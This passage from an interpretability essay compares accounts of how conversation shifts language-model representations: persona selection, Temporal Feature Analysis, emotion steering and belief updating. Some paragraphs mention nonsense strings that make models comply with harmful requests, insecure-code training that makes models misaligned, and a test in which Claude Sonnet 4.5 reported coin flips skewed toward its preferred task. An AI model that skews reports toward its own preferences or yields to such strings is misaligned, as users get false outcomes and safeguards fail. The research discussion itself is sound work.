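When a model played Darwin, its truth scores for his beliefs hardly moved towards "true", so knowing the role was not enough to predict which representations would change. There is also no obvious character for a model to select when it builds a grid from a list of unrelated words.

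Some behaviour is hard to attribute to any plausible character. Researchers have found nonsense strings that make models comply with harmful requests, and Marks and colleagues doubt that a model treats such a string as evidence that the Assistant is compliant. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and then immediately corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model is still simulating the Assistant, but badly. That may be right, but the account is difficult to refute if it can attribute cases that don't fit to poor simulation.

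In another of their examples, a user announces a coin flip that will decide between a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and one it dislikes, and the model has to complete the user's sentence. When heads meant the preferred task, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants of the test, the base model gave each outcome a probability of around 50%. This shouldn't happen if the Assistant's preferences applied only when the Assistant was speaking. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations, including that the Assistant's traits carry over when the model writes as someone else and that the model has preferences of its own, but the result doesn't distinguish between them.

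In the comments on *the persona selection model*, one reader objected that much of the evidence could have been read as support whatever the result. If training on insecure code hadn't made models misaligned, the reader argued, supporters could have said that most insecure code comes from careless but well-meaning programmers. An author replied with a clearer example, in which training a model to use archaic bird names led it to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century. The reader agreed that the opposite result would have been harder to explain as support.

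The same worry applies to conversations, because one can usually think of a character that fits a change after seeing it. To test role selection properly, researchers would have to name the character in advance, predict which questions it would answer differently from the default assistant, and check that readings for the other questions don't change. If the same claims had the same effect whether the model's character, the user or someone in a story made them, that would be evidence against role selection.

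### Context as the statistics of text

Activations may also depend on context because a text's topic, speaker and setting persist from one word to the next, and a model has to carry that information along to predict the text well. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue that a popular tool for interpreting models ignores this persistence.

The tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. If *xₜ* is the activation at token *t*, *D* is the dictionary and *zₜ* lists how much of each direction to use, training minimises

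*Σₜ ‖xₜ − Dzₜ‖² + λ Σₜ R(zₜ)*.

The first sum is the error. The second, *R*, penalises using many directions at once, so most entries of *zₜ* are zero. Researchers then look at the texts where each direction is active and try to give it a meaning, such as "optimism" or "slang".

The penalty has a separate term for each token. One can read a penalty as the negative logarithm of a prior probability, and a sum of logarithms corresponds to a product of probabilities:

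*P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ P(z₁) × … × P(z_T)*.

This is the formula for independent draws from one distribution, so the usual sparse autoencoder assumes that the features active at one token are independent of those active at the next. It also assumes that a token late in a text needs about as many features as an early one. Data can override this prior, so the features the autoencoder finds may still be correlated. But when an activation requires more features than the autoencoder is allowed to use, the autoencoder may describe two very similar activations with different sets of features.

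Real activations don't match these assumptions. Lubana and colleagues found that the number of dimensions needed to describe them rises steadily through a text. They also tried to rebuild each activation from earlier ones, and 500 tokens of context explained up to 80% of its variance. Some of that comes from having so many vectors to combine, and the rest reflects real continuity in the text. In Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 entries, 500 random vectors would explain about 22% of the variance in another random vector.

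Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into two parts. An attention layer computes the predictable part as a weighted average of features from earlier tokens, and a sparse autoencoder describes the new part, which is whatever remains. For example, suppose the earlier activations are (2, 0) and (4, 0) and the current one is (3, 1). With equal weights, the predictable part is (3, 0) and the new part is (0, 1). The term "predictable" is slightly too strong, because the method uses the current activation to choose the weights. It measures how well earlier activations can reconstruct the current one, which is easier than predicting it in advance.

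The method rebuilt activations about as accurately as standard sparse autoencoders. In 50 synthetic stories, the predictable parts of two tokens were much more similar when the tokens came from the same event, while standard sparse autoencoders showed little of this structure. In chats, the predictable part separated the user's words from the assistant's and followed a fairly smooth path through each conversation. It also recovered the map in a graph-tracing task. Replacing the predictable part with that of another word changed the model's predictions as expected for four of the nine words, and no other code allowed such an edit.

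This account predicts that representations will move slowly within an event or a speaker's turn and jump at the boundaries. It would be hard to defend if shuffled sentences produced the same slow movement as coherent ones. But it doesn't predict which way a particular reading will move. A conversation praising chakras and one debunking them could have very similar patterns of topic and turn-taking but push the model's answers in opposite directions.

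It does suggest a useful check on reversed truth readings. Researchers could apply a frozen probe separately to the predictable and new parts of each answer's activation. If the reading reversed only in the predictable part, the cause would be information carried over from the conversation, not the model's processing of the answer itself. The method can't yet settle this alone, because Lubana and colleagues did little tuning, ran few causal tests, and found that it worked poorly in a late layer of Llama.

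### Emotions over the course of a story

Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, combine belief updating with the idea that related concepts have positions in a shared space. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short stories and, after every sentence, asked it to rate the story from 0 to 10 for happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust. In one story, the happiness rating dropped when the hero fell into a hole and recovered when he rescued the creatures trapped there.

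In separate runs, the researchers recorded the activation at the end of each sentence without asking the model anything. A linear probe on these activations predicted the ratings with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Meandering on Manifolds*, Goodfire's plain-language account of the study, cites this accuracy as a reason to trust the model's ratings. The activation comes before the question, so this is a real prediction, but the study doesn't compare it with predictions made from the story's text or from the previous rating.

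The researchers then reduced both the ratings and the activations to simple maps. Distances between the six emotions correlated at 0.92 across the two maps, though six emotions give only 15 distances. Both maps resembled one based on human judgements of how pleasant and intense each emotion is. The correlation was still 0.71 for a set of arbitrary concepts, so much of the agreement doesn't require a neatly organised domain.

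Steering towards one emotion also changed other emotions. For example, steering towards sadness raised anger and lowered happiness, and the size of these side effects correlated at 0.65 with how close the emotions were on the map. When the researchers steered with probe directions at a single layer, later layers undid the change, so they had to steer seven layers at once. Vectors computed from differences of means worked at one layer. The fixed contribution *am* in the belief equation therefore depends on choosing a vector whose effect later layers don't undo.

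The study describes a story as a path through possible beliefs but doesn't predict the next step. The researchers say this is difficult because the evidence in free text varies widely from one passage to another. In the persona experiments, they could count examples instead.

### Can the accounts all be right?

Belief updating and role selection are largely compatible, because the hidden concept can be a character. Suppose a model gives a 2% chance to being a mystic and 98% to being the usual assistant. The mystic would say "Yes" to a question about the power of chakras 95% of the time, and the assistant 5% of the time. The overall chance of "Yes" is

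*0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.07*.

If the conversation raises the chance of the mystic to 90%, the chance of "Yes" becomes 86%. When the question is whether sound travels through a vacuum, the mystic says "Yes" 4% of the time and the assistant 2%, so the same change of character raises the chance of "Yes" only from about 2% to 4%. This would explain why answers about the topic reversed while answers about basic science mostly didn't. It doesn't explain why a truth probe should also reverse, unless the probe tracks what the current character accepts or the answer that fits the conversation.

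A model would learn to do this partly because the speaker in a text usually stays the same for more than one sentence, so working out who is speaking improves the prediction of later words. Information about the speaker would also belong in Lubana and colleagues' predictable part.

None of the accounts identifies the parts of a model that produce the change. Shanahan and colleagues deliberately take no position on whether characters are represented inside the model, and Marks and colleagues point to relevant features without explaining how a conversation selects among them. The attention layer in Temporal Feature Analysis is part of the measuring tool, not the model. Belief updating comes closest to specifying a mechanism, because it describes how a vector added at a particular layer combines with the examples in the prompt. But Bigelow and colleagues do not explain where or how the model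 accumulates the evidence.

Induction circuits are a more concrete explanation because they consist of specific attention heads that researchers can switch off, but so far they explain random walks better than beliefs or personas. Switching off heads could also test the belief equation. If certain heads carry evidence from the persona examples, switching them off should bring *γ* close to zero while leaving the starting odds *b* and the effect of steering *a* largely unchanged.
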